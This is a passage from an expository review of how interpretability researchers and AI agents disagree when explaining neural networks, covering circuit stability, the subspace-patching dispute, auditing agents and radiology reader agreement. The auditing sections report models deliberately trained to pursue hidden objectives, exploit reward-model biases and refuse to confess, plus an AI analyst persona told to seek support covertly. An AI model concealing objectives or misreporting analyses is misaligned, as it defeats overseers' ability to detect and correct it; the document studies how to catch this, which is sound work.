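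Part of the problem is that a connection's importance varies from one prompt to the next. When Méloux and colleagues measured it exactly in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation was often about half the average, and with a fast approximation it was often larger than the average. As a result, small changes in the dataset can push many connections above or below the cut-off.

As in Mahale's study, some of the unstable circuits were also poor explanations. For the indirect object task in the instruction-trained Llama model, seven combinations of settings produced circuits with 3 to 12 connections. Some of these circuits had almost nothing in common, but each gave a different answer from the whole model on at least 69 per cent of prompts. An analyst who checked faithfulness first would have rejected all seven.

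Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers resample their data at least 100 times and report the average overlap. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, though a stable circuit could still be wrong.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use resampling to choose the connections as well. Their method deletes a random part of the dataset, finds a circuit, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps only the components that appear in nearly every circuit. The team proves, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that its decisions about which components to include or exclude would stay the same if someone made up to r changes to the dataset, where a change means adding, removing or replacing one example:

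r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

Here p is the probability of deleting each example, and τ is the share of circuits that must agree. With the team's usual settings for image networks, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. Deleting more examples each time strengthens the guarantee but leaves less data for finding each circuit.

On the indirect object task, the certified circuit and the ordinary EAP-IG circuit were both 100 per cent accurate, but the certified circuit had 58 per cent fewer connections. It still contained 12.9 per cent of the network's connections, or about 4,200 by Mahale's count, which is far too many for a person to label one by one.

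The guarantee covers changes to the dataset but not to the metric, the ablation or the discovery method. In Mahale's study, the wording and the sample of prompts had the least effect on the claims. Agreeing on either lowered the flip rate by less than one percentage point, while agreeing on the metric lowered it by almost 14 points. Two analysts could therefore each produce a certified circuit and still make conflicting claims.

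Mahale's own remedy would cover the other settings. Anyone filing a claim would list the settings a competent analyst could defend, with a source for each, and report how many of the analyses lead to that claim. The regulator would not have to decide which settings are right. But a company could make its claim look stable by listing only settings that support it, so someone would still have to judge whether the list was fair.

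## The dispute over subspace patching

In most of the cases so far, interpreters who disagreed had read different text, used different settings or asked different questions about the network. In a dispute that began in 2023, two teams used the same method on the same network and got nearly the same numbers, but disagreed about whether one of the results was an illusion.

The method was *subspace patching*, a form of activation patching that replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. If v is a direction of length 1, the new activation is:

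new activation = old activation + (p′ − p) × v

Here p is how far the old activation extends along v, and p′ is the same quantity for the activation from the other input. An interpreter can choose v by hand or learn it with *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains v until the patch changes the output in the intended way.

If patching along v makes the model behave as though the input had changed, it is natural to conclude that the model stores the relevant information along v.

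### A patch through an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this conclusion can be wrong because the patch itself can create an illusion, unlike the BERT illusion, which came from the text that interpreters read.

A patch works only if the two inputs differ along v and changes along v affect the output. A direction that the network really uses has both properties. But the sum of two unrelated directions, one with each property, can also have both.

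The team's toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden neurons, and outputs x again:

| Neuron | Value | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected | x | 0 |
| Dormant | 0 | 2 |
| Working | x | 1 |

Suppose the interpreter runs the network on x = 1 and patches in values from x = 5. Patching the working neuron changes the output to 5. Patching the disconnected neuron leaves the output at 1, because its weight is zero. Patching the dormant neuron also leaves the output at 1, because it is zero for both inputs.

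Now the interpreter patches along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected and dormant neurons equally:

1. The two activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). They extend 1/√2 and 5/√2 along v, a difference of 4/√2.
2. Multiplying this difference by v gives (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding that to the old activation gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

This patch gives the same result as patching the working neuron, even though the working neuron keeps its old value of 1. The patch uses the difference in the disconnected neuron's value to activate the dormant neuron.

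### Tests on GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in the indirect object task. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, the S-inhibition heads signal to the name movers whether to avoid the earlier or the later name. An MLP layer, a block of 3,072 neurons that seemed to contribute little, sits between these two groups of heads. The block's output has only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neurons' activity cannot affect anything later in the model.

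The team used DAS to find a direction in this MLP layer for the order of the names. They trained another in the residual stream, the list of numbers to which every layer adds its output. They tested both on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording, patching between pairs that differed only in the order of the names. A fall of 100 per cent in the logit difference would mean that the model no longer preferred either name.

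| What the patch replaced | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

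Replacing the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name, but replacing one direction within it removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared when the team dropped the disconnected part of the direction, which has no effect when patched alone. Dropping the disconnected part of the residual stream direction made little difference. The team accepts the residual stream direction as a real representation of name order, so they object to how interpreters use DAS rather than to the method itself.

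They also replaced the MLP layer's weights with random ones, trained DAS on the resulting activity, then took the change caused by the patch and added it to the real layer's output. The direction they found had an even stronger effect than the original.

For factual recall, the team used the larger GPT-2 XL and 40 pairs of facts. For each pair, they trained a direction to replace one answer with the other, such as making the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Many of these patches worked, but the effect disappeared when the team removed the disconnected part or replaced the whole MLP layer. They also showed that such patches are closely related to a common way of editing facts that makes a small change to one layer's weights. This could explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

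### The reply

The researchers who developed DAS rejected the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) repeated the indirect object experiment and got results close to the original ones. (This is a different team from the Wu and colleagues who studied group multiplication.) The MLP direction produced the intended answer 4 per cent of the time, and the residual stream direction did so 70 per cent of the time.

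Wu and colleagues object mainly to the definition of an illusory direction. As they read it, a direction is illusory if the patch becomes much weaker without the part that cannot affect the output. They apply this to the working neuron in the toy network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, 0.4, 0.2), which can affect the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which cannot. They calculate that patching along the first of these alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the definition would classify as illusory a neuron that Makelov and colleagues consider correct. Wu and colleagues expect this to happen often, because a network's activity naturally varies in directions that later layers ignore.

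They also regard the MLP result as a failure to find anything, because a direction that flips 4.2 per cent of answers is a poor explanation of a model that gets 91.6 per cent right. They often see much higher figures in their own work. They add that the logit difference can fall substantially without changing the model's behaviour. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves, but the answer stays the same.

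That example is a near tie, which is unusual in this task. At the average logit difference in the original experiment, the right name is about 27 times as probable as the wrong one, and reducing that difference by 46.7 per cent would leave it about six times as probable. Makelov and colleagues had also pointed out that four heads write the signal and three others do most of the reading, so a single component can matter without flipping the answer by itself.

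Both teams nevertheless conclude that the MLP layer plays little part in handling name order. They disagree about whether DAS gave a false positive. An interpreter who required a high rate of flipped answers would have dismissed the MLP direction, while one who looked at the logit difference might have accepted it.

The objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. The team trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to force one particular answer and would probably fail on any other fact. This criticism does not apply to the indirect object experiment, where the team tested on new sentences.

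Makelov and colleagues do not appear to have published a point-by-point answer, but the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* lists Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, as an additional author. That version still describes an illusion but adds that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

### What the calculations settle

The figure of 1.8 depends on how the direction is scaled. The patching formula assumes a direction of length 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) is only about 0.45 long, which weakens the patch. Makelov and colleagues define their test as patching along the line that this part spans, which means rescaling it to length 1. The output is then 5, with no loss, so the working neuron passes. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the parts and expect this to make the supposed illusion larger, but in the toy network rescaling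 removes it.

The corrected calculation does not show that the test works, because the illusory direction also gives 5. The toy network has a single output, so after rescaling, every direction that affects the output has the same relevant part. GPT-2's MLP layer has 768 outputs, so different directions can have different relevant parts, and the test can be informative there.

Both papers also show that the toy network has no uniquely correct direction. An interpreter can describe its hidden activity with three new axes, one of which is the illusory direction. In this description, that axis carries x to the output, and the old working neuron is a mixture of a disconnected axis and a dormant one. The network computes the same thing under either description. Wu and colleagues compare this to writing x as x − x + x, which contains two copies of the answer.

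A calculation in *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) bears on the role of training. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that if an activation is divided into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. So if the MLP direction had an effect of 46.7 per cent and the whole layer −8 per cent, the rest of the layer must have had an effect of about −55 per cent.

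Training that rewards ever larger effects will favour directions whose effects the rest of the activation normally offsets. In fourteen models, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the final state before the output. With the usual training objective, patching along the learned direction had a much larger effect than replacing the entire input. When they changed only the objective, to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that training choices matter. It also supports the original warning, because interpreters commonly use objectives that reward larger effects.

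### What an explanation has to do

The remaining disagreement is about what makes an account of a network faithful. Wu and colleagues consider an account faithful to the extent that it predicts what the network does under a given set of interventions. They accept that several accounts may meet this standard, and that their framework cannot determine which one matches the network's structure. By this standard, a dormant pathway is an interesting fact about the network rather than an illusion.

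Makelov and colleagues want to know which route the network takes in ordinary use. They admit that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a "true" explanation, and that the MLP layer might contain two real signals that cancel. They consider this unlikely because the signals would have to cancel almost exactly, and because similar directions should exist in almost any MLP layer between two communicating components. They also assume that attention heads and MLP layers are natural units. If interpreters could freely mix the activity of different components, as in the toy network, they would have much weaker grounds for calling the direction illusory.

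Wu and colleagues' standard may be enough for someone who only wants to control the output, but it cannot support the claim that a particular layer has learned to represent name order. The experiment with random weights is the best evidence of this limitation, and it does not depend on how anyone defines an illusion. If DAS can find an effective direction in a layer with random weights, finding one in the trained layer is weak evidence of what that layer has learned.

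Later work has made it harder to rely on interventions alone. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may use any mapping between the two, however complicated. They therefore have to assume something in advance about how networks store information.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that limiting the mapping to linear ones does not remove the problem. They imagine a language model with one direction that distinguishes "man" from "woman" and another that controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". A patch along a combination of the two could make the verb plural because the subject is a woman, a rule the model does not follow. Both directions are active in ordinary use, so this kind of error does not require a dormant pathway. They found similar false features with DAS in grammatical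 agreement and two-digit addition. However, they define a false feature as one that links two causally independent directions, and they define that independence only informally, so the interpreter still has to judge whether two directions are independent.

Using a hidden pathway can be harmless, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes such cases from ones that undermine claims about how a network normally works. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a way to test methods for telling them apart. The test adds known pathways that have no effect on ordinary test prompts, then checks which methods detect an intervention that uses them. This can show how well a method works, once researchers agree that the added pathways should not count as part of the explanation.

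### Stating assumptions in advance

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers should state their *identification assumptions*, the conditions under which an observed effect supports a claim about its cause. Economists already expect this of papers that make causal claims. In activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch does not work through a dormant pathway.

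Lin and Liu audited ten papers, including Wang and colleagues' study of the indirect object circuit, the paper that introduced DAS, and Makelov and colleagues' critique:

| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper state its identification assumptions in a dedicated section? | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Does it test whether its claim could be false? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Does it treat a score, such as faithfulness, as enough to support a causal claim? | 5 | 3 | 2 |

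In the top row, "partly" means that the paper discusses some assumptions but has no section dedicated to them. Makelov and colleagues' paper is one of the six marked "partly", and one of the two that clearly separate scores from causal claims.

One person coded all ten papers, which Lin and Liu had picked deliberately, so the counts do not show how common the problem is. In a larger audit of 30 papers, two people coded independently. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it relied on a score instead. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements, 19 or 26 of the papers relied on a score. They also report that none of the 30 had a dedicated section on assumptions, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details, so they could not have known whether the main text had one.

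Lin and Liu propose that authors say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and, if so, how they identify the cause. Authors would then list their assumptions, test each one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if that assumption were false.

Such a list could have narrowed the dispute over subspace patching. If both teams had agreed beforehand on a measure of success, they would have had less reason to argue about whether flipping 4.2 per cent of answers was a failure or reducing the logit difference by 46.7 per cent was a success. Stating clearly that each factual recall patch applied to only one pair of facts would also have limited what readers could infer from the patches.

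Lin and Liu's proposal would probably not have resolved the main disagreement, because both teams had already disclosed much of what caused it. Makelov and colleagues state their assumption about natural units, and Wu and colleagues explain what their framework cannot determine. Lin and Liu do not discuss Wu and colleagues' reply. The proposal would help readers see why the teams disagree, but readers would still have to decide whether an explanation must describe the pathway a network normally uses.

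## Human teams and AI agents given the same model to explain

Neither side in the dispute over subspace patching could check its account against a known answer, because nobody designed how GPT-2 handles the order of names. Researchers can create a known answer by training a model to behave in a particular way and asking other people to work out what it was trained to do. It is easier to give new analysts a circuit that somebody has already described and compare the two descriptions, but the earlier description is itself only an interpretation.

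### Four teams and a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues ran an "auditing game". A red team trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to keep this objective hidden. Four other teams then tried to discover the objective.

The teams could use tests of the model's behaviour, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that several of them identified the objective and the particular biases. The successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the one team without access to the data failed.

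That failure shows little about the people on the team, because their access to the data also differed. Analysts who have the data can search it for clues to the objective, but otherwise they have to infer the objective from the model's behavior or activations. The successful teams showed that independent analysts can reach the same correct answer, but not that they could have done so by studying the network alone.

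Marks and colleagues could not give the unsuccessful team the data and have it start again in a new role, because people who have learned the answer cannot repeat the game. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so new teams could now compete with equal access. However, the release also describes the model's objective, so the organisers would need skilled auditors who had not read about it.

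### AI agents in the same game

Researchers can restart an AI agent from the same state as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that plays the auditing game by chatting with the model, searching its training data and using interpretability tools. In one run, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and it confirmed this by chatting with the model.

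A single agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of runs and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When the team ran many agents in parallel and had another agent pool their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Extra attempts alone could explain this rise. If four independent agents each have a 13 per cent chance of success, at least one will succeed 43 per cent of the time, though the pooling agent still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

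The single-agent result also shows how much chance can matter. At a success rate of 13 per cent, two runs of the same agent with the same tools would end in one success and one failure about 23 per cent of the time. Human teams may be more consistent, but one attempt per team is not enough to measure that.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data mattered most for winning. Anthropic had developed its AI agent on the same game, so the agent's success rate may not carry over to other models. The agent also struggled to keep track of long investigations in ways that a person would not, so the tools that helped it most might not be the most helpful to people.

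### One agent with different tools

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) kept the interpreter the same and changed its tools. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. Some models learned the behaviour from sample conversations and others from documents describing it. Each model then received one of two kinds of training not to confess to its behaviour.

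The investigator was always Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model in every condition, and in most it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. These are some of the results:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A second model writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
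| A second model writes varied prompts, and the target produces the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second model writes varied openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of 50 conversations between the target and another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The tools alone changed the success rate by almost 36 percentage points. Two equally skilled human teams with different access could therefore have very different success rates.

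Extra evidence could make the agent better at finding one behaviour and worse at finding another. It identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with the conversation summaries and 17 without them. But with the summaries, it found a planted concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60. The summaries came mostly from scenarios about high-stakes sabotage and may have distracted the agent from what ordinary conversation would have revealed.

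The benefit of looking inside a model depended on how it had been trained. Across five tools that read or change activations, the average success rate rose from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. The tools made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The document method was inspired by the original auditing game, which may partly explain why interpretability tools were so useful in that game.

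Some tools produced accurate clues when the team tested them separately but did not help the agent. The agent sometimes used these tools too little, failed to separate the clues from noise, or did not turn the clues into a hypothesis. Two interpreters with equal access to the same tools could reach different findings for the same reasons.

### An agent explains six published circuits

Earlier studies of AI agents mostly asked them to label SAE features. In March 2026, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* reported a harder comparison, in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 explained the components of circuits that human researchers had already analysed. The agent did not have to find the circuits. It received a list of components and 20 prompts for each task, then studied one component at a time:

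1. It read some initial results, including where the component attends and which words its output favours.
2. It wrote down several hypotheses and designed experiments to test them. It could write new prompts and use activation patching.
3. It revised its hypotheses in the light of the results and repeated the process until it was satisfied.
4. Claude then grouped the components by their descriptions, without running more experiments.

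The agent made an average of 14.2 tool calls for each component. In one series of tests, it changed the verb in the indirect object sentences, repeated a name, and replaced the two people with a company and its client.

The team measured agreement with the published explanations in three ways. *Component functionality accuracy* is the share of individual component descriptions that a judge, GPT-5, matched to the right published group. For *cluster functionality accuracy*, GPT-5 matched the agent's description of each group to a published group. The score is the share of the agent's group that belongs to that published group, averaged over all the agent's groups. *Component assignment accuracy* ignores the descriptions. It pairs the agent's groups with the published groups so that as many components as possible fall in paired groups, then counts those components.

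Suppose researchers put heads A, B and C in one group and D and E in another, while the agent grouped A with B, and C with D and E. The best pairing of the agent's groups with the researchers' groups puts four of the five heads in the right place, so assignment accuracy is 0.80. If the judge matches both group descriptions correctly, cluster functionality accuracy is the average of 2/2 and 2/3, or 0.83. Component functionality accuracy could still be 1, because the agent might have described C correctly before Claude put it in the wrong group.

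None of these measures corrects for chance. The last column below, calculated from the published groups, shows the component functionality accuracy an agent would score by assigning every component the most common role.

| Task | Model | Components | Groups | Most common role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 Small | 18 | 6 | 22% |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 | 29% |
| Larger year | GPT-2 Small | 12 | 2 | 67% |
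| Last letter of an acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 | 3 | 50% |
| Colour of an object | GPT-2 Medium | 27 | 3 | 41% |
| Object in a box | Llama-7B | 64 | 4 | 63% |

Some of the groupings are also easy to guess. In the task with years, one published group contains only attention heads and the other only MLP layers, so an agent could separate them without running experiments. The system grouped components separately for each token position, as earlier researchers had done, which supplied part of the answer.

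The agent's explanations scored fairly high but usually did not match the human ones perfectly. A simpler system, which gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one step, did about as well. Designing its own experiments may have improved the agent's explanations in ways the scores could not detect, since they measure only whether the final explanation resembles the published one.

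The agent's account of one name mover in the indirect object circuit shows how coarse this comparison can be. The agent concluded that the head identifies the person who has not yet acted and promotes that person as the recipient. In Wang and colleagues' account, the head copies whichever name it attends to, and other heads reduce its attention to the subject. Because the agent studied the head alone, it attributed to that head a step that other heads may perform. A judge choosing among the published descriptions would probably still match the agent's account to the name movers.

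### Doubts about the published answers

When the agent disagreed with a published label, the label was sometimes inaccurate. Earlier researchers had described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, which should attend to the token immediately before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. The team then tested the head on 150 examples from the Pile and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of them.

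The original label still describes a real tendency, since random selection among dozens of earlier tokens would land on the previous one far less than 42 per cent of the time. The researchers had also labelled the head for its role in indirect object sentences, and the Pile contains many other kinds of text. But someone who used the label to predict the head's attention on general text would be wrong more often than right.

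The task of remembering which object is in which box raised a similar doubt about a whole group of heads. Researchers had labelled 40 heads as *value fetchers*, meaning that they attend to the correct object and copy it to the output. In a check on 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 attended most strongly to the correct object more than half the time. The share of examples in which a head did so ranged from 2 to 90 per cent. The outputs of five heads usually favoured an object from the wrong box above any other word.

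The group of heads might still fetch the right object if many weak contributions add up. The label would then describe the group better than the individual heads, and an agent that studied each head separately could be marked wrong for an accurate description.

### Answers the agent may have remembered

Agreement with published work is also hard to interpret when the agent may have read that work during training. When the team asked Claude about the indirect object circuit without giving it any experimental results, it correctly listed all three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads by layer and number. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

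Claude had effectively seen the solution, but nothing in the agent's ordinary work made this obvious. It did not mention recognising the task, most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper, and its answers were not perfect. For the box task, Claude said it did not know the published circuit, but it guessed a broadly similar sequence of steps. An interpreter who knows how researchers usually explain such tasks may therefore agree with them before examining the network.

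To find out whether the agent used the experiments at all, the team mixed its results with randomly shuffled versions of themselves:

reported result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The agent's score fell sharply once α exceeded 0.7. If the agent had relied only on memory, its score should have stayed about the same as α rose, so memory cannot fully explain its performance.

The small effect at lower levels is harder to interpret. Suppose a head gives 80 per cent of its attention to "Mary". At α = 0.7, the real result contributes only 24 points of attention to "Mary", while the shuffled result typically gives 56 points to some other token. One such result would be misleading, but an agent could recover the pattern by comparing many prompts, because the real peak stays on the right name while the false one moves. The agent could also fill the gaps from memory, and the test cannot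 show which it did.

### Exchanging heads instead of comparing words

The team also proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The test exchanges the weights that determine where a head attends separately from those that determine what it writes. It then averages the two effects to get a distance between the heads:

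distance = ½ (√JSD for attention + √JSD for writing)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the next-token probabilities change, and is zero if they stay the same. The team measured these distances on 40 examples per task, then calculated a *silhouette score* for each grouping. The score ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when heads are close to members of their own group and far from the nearest other group.

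| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Indirect object, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups of heads scored higher than random groups in every task, which is evidence that the researchers found something real about the networks. The evidence is weakest for the colour task, where heads in the same published group were hardly more interchangeable than heads in different groups. The agent's best run scored higher than the published groups in three tasks, but the team picked that run using the same score, so some of its advantage may be luck.

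In four of the five tasks, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree more with the published ones. There was almost no relationship for the indirect object task in Pythia, whose circuit contains the disputed previous-token head.

Exchanging two heads can fail even when they do the same job, because heads in different layers may need their inputs in different forms. The test also assesses only the grouping, so a group of interchangeable heads would get a high score even if the interpreter had described all of them incorrectly.

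### Analysts who are told what to expect

In the circuit study, every run of the agent had the same instructions. An experiment on how expectations affect findings has to vary the instructions, and the largest such experiment studied ordinary data analysis rather than the inside of a neural network.

Giving human teams and AI agents the same model to explain follows a well-known 2018 study, in which Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 human teams the same data and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not, so two teams chosen at random would have reached different conclusions 44 per cent of the time. Some of this disagreement may be less serious than it sounds, because similar estimates can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for statistical significance.

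*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) replaced the human teams with AI agents. It used the football data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and surveys of American voters. Each agent received one dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, then chose its own methods. The researchers varied the language model and the persona its instructions gave it. One persona was neutral, one doubted the hypothesis and one believed it. Another was told to search for analyses that supported the hypothesis, and the most extreme was told to do this by any means and not disclose it.

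The experiment had 4,946 runs. The share of agents that supported the hypothesis was higher under the most extreme persona than under the doubting one, by 34 percentage points for the voter surveys and 66 for the programming trial. The difference between the doubting and believing personas was modest, so in this experiment an instruction to search for support mattered much more than an expectation of finding it. Human studies have also found only a weak link between analysts' prior beliefs and their results.

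A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected a third of them. It rejected 21 to 23 per cent of runs by the neutral, doubting and believing personas, and more than half of those by the two that searched for support. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap between personas but did not remove it, so some analyses aimed at a chosen conclusion were good enough to pass. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts and had the fewest runs rejected. It may have been the most careful analyst or have favoured work that resembled its own.

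The results may not transfer directly to interpretability. Unlike an analyst with a fixed dataset, an interpreter can collect new observations by running the network on new inputs or altering its parts. Telling interpreters to find support for a claim might therefore affect their conclusions less, provided that somebody runs the experiments that could refute it. But interpreters also have many settings to choose from, and Mahale's study of the indirect object circuit shows how much these choices can change a claim, even when the interpreter is not aiming for a particular conclusion.

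More precise instructions can reduce the variation. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the football study, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's original result. The choices that the method left open made little difference in that case.

### Models that read interpretability papers

Readers have to interpret the published claims in turn. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see whether the wording went further than the evidence. They placed each method and each claim on a ladder with three rungs:

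- **Association.** Certain activations predict whether a model will refuse a request.
- **Intervention.** Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses.
- **Counterfactual.** On one particular prompt that the model answered, it would have refused if the activations had been different.

The study recorded a gap when a claim stood on a higher rung than its method. A typical example is a paper that uses activation patching, an intervention, and then describes the result as "the circuit" for a task. The word "the" can suggest that no other circuit could perform the task, which patching does not show.

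Seven language models classified the same claims using the same written rules. The models were given the claims and did not have to find them in the papers, which removed one possible source of disagreement.

| What the models judged | Krippendorff's alpha | All seven agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Rung of the method | 0.66 | 69.9% |
| Rung of the claim | 0.56 | 34.4% |
| Size of the gap | 0.56 | 41.4% |
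| Confidence in the judgement | 0.11 | 5.9% |

Joshi and colleagues had decided in advance that an alpha above 0.6 would count as substantial agreement. Judgements of the methods met this standard, but judgements of the claims, which depend on what authors mean by words like "represents", did not. The models may have agreed partly because they were trained on many of the same texts, so the team treats the models' agreement as a check on consistency, not accuracy.

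The share of claims found to go beyond their evidence depended on both the model and the procedure. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main classification in an interactive session, with tools for finding papers and some human supervision, and put the share at 53.5 per cent. When it classified the same claims again with one fixed prompt per claim, the share was 41.9 per cent. With that fixed prompt, the seven models' figures ranged from 34.4 to 65.6 per cent.

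Joshi and colleagues warn against using the 53.5 per cent figure as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. It measures how strongly someone could read the wording, and many authors may write "the circuit" when they mean only the one they found. The rules also ignored hedges, so "may encode" was given the same rung as "encodes".

The study's own documents define "encodes" differently. The rules for the models place it on the counterfactual rung, while a checklist for authors at the end of the paper places "X encodes Y" on the association rung. A researcher who trains a successful probe and writes that the model "encodes" a property is therefore claiming two rungs too much under the rules for the models, but is not overclaiming under the checklist.

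## Agreement between readers in radiology

Researchers have only recently begun to measure how often interpreters of neural networks disagree. For decades, radiologists have compared their readings of the same images, and they often learn later, from a biopsy or the patient's health, which of them was right. This lets them measure agreement and accuracy in the same study.

### Ten radiologists and 150 mammograms

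Elmore and colleagues (1994) asked ten radiologists to read mammograms from the same 150 women. Laboratory tests had confirmed cancer in 27 of the women, and the other 123 showed no sign of it after three years of follow-up. The radiologists did not know who had cancer or what the study was testing.

Each radiologist classified each mammogram as normal, probably benign, indeterminate or suspicious. The median agreement between pairs of radiologists was 0.47 on a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when two ratings are close, such as "normal" and "probably benign".

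The radiologists' recommendations also varied. One advised immediate further tests for 11 per cent of the women without cancer (about 14 women), and another for 65 per cent (about 80). For the women with cancer, the figures ranged from 74 to 96 per cent (20 to 26 women).

The disagreement looks more serious when counted by patient than by pair of radiologists. In 3 per cent of comparisons between two radiologists, one recommended routine follow-up and the other a biopsy. But 25 per cent of the women had at least one such conflict among their ten readings. Ten radiologists form 45 pairs, so these women had only about five conflicting pairs each, on average. Elmore and colleagues consider the pairwise figure more conservative, because among ten readers at least one is likely to disagree.

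Howard's 1994 thesis on the same ten radiologists, *Variability of radiologists' mammographic interpretations and recommendations for management*, reports that their sensitivity, the share of cancers they correctly diagnosed, ranged from 37 to 85 per cent. The radiologists with high sensitivity often also recommended tests for many healthy women. Some of the difference therefore came from how much suspicion each radiologist required before recommending a test, rather than from skill.

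The radiologists read the mammograms again five months later, and they agreed with their own earlier readings more than they had agreed with each other. They then met to discuss their disagreements, which they attributed mainly to differences in what they saw, how they characterised it and how readily they became concerned.

Because the researchers knew who had cancer, they could tell a strict reader from an inaccurate one. Elhage and colleagues could not do this when one of their evaluators accepted only half as many neurons as the other two. That evaluator may have been the most accurate of the three or just the strictest.

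### Finding nodules in lung scans

Before radiologists can classify an abnormality, they have to find it. Armato, McNitt-Gray and colleagues (2007), in *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC)*, studied how well experienced radiologists agree on the location of lung nodules, small growths that may or may not be cancer. Four radiologists, each with at least 15 years' experience, independently marked the nodules in each CT scan. They then saw the others' marks, without names, and could change their own. These are the results for nodules of at least 3 mm in the first 30 scans:

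| Radiologists who marked the nodule | Before seeing other marks | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 71 | 59 |
| At least two | 42 | 42 |
| At least three | 27 | 30 |
| All four | 24 | 27 |

The share of nodules marked by all four radiologists rose from 34 to 46 per cent, but the number rose by only three. The share also rose because radiologists reclassified or withdrew 12 nodules that only one of them had marked.

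Seeing each other's marks did not always increase agreement among the radiologists. For 29 abnormalities of various kinds, the only radiologist who had marked the abnormality withdrew that mark, while at least one colleague added a mark after seeing it. Armato and colleagues could not tell whether a radiologist who added a mark had overlooked the abnormality at first or had seen it and decided it did not count.

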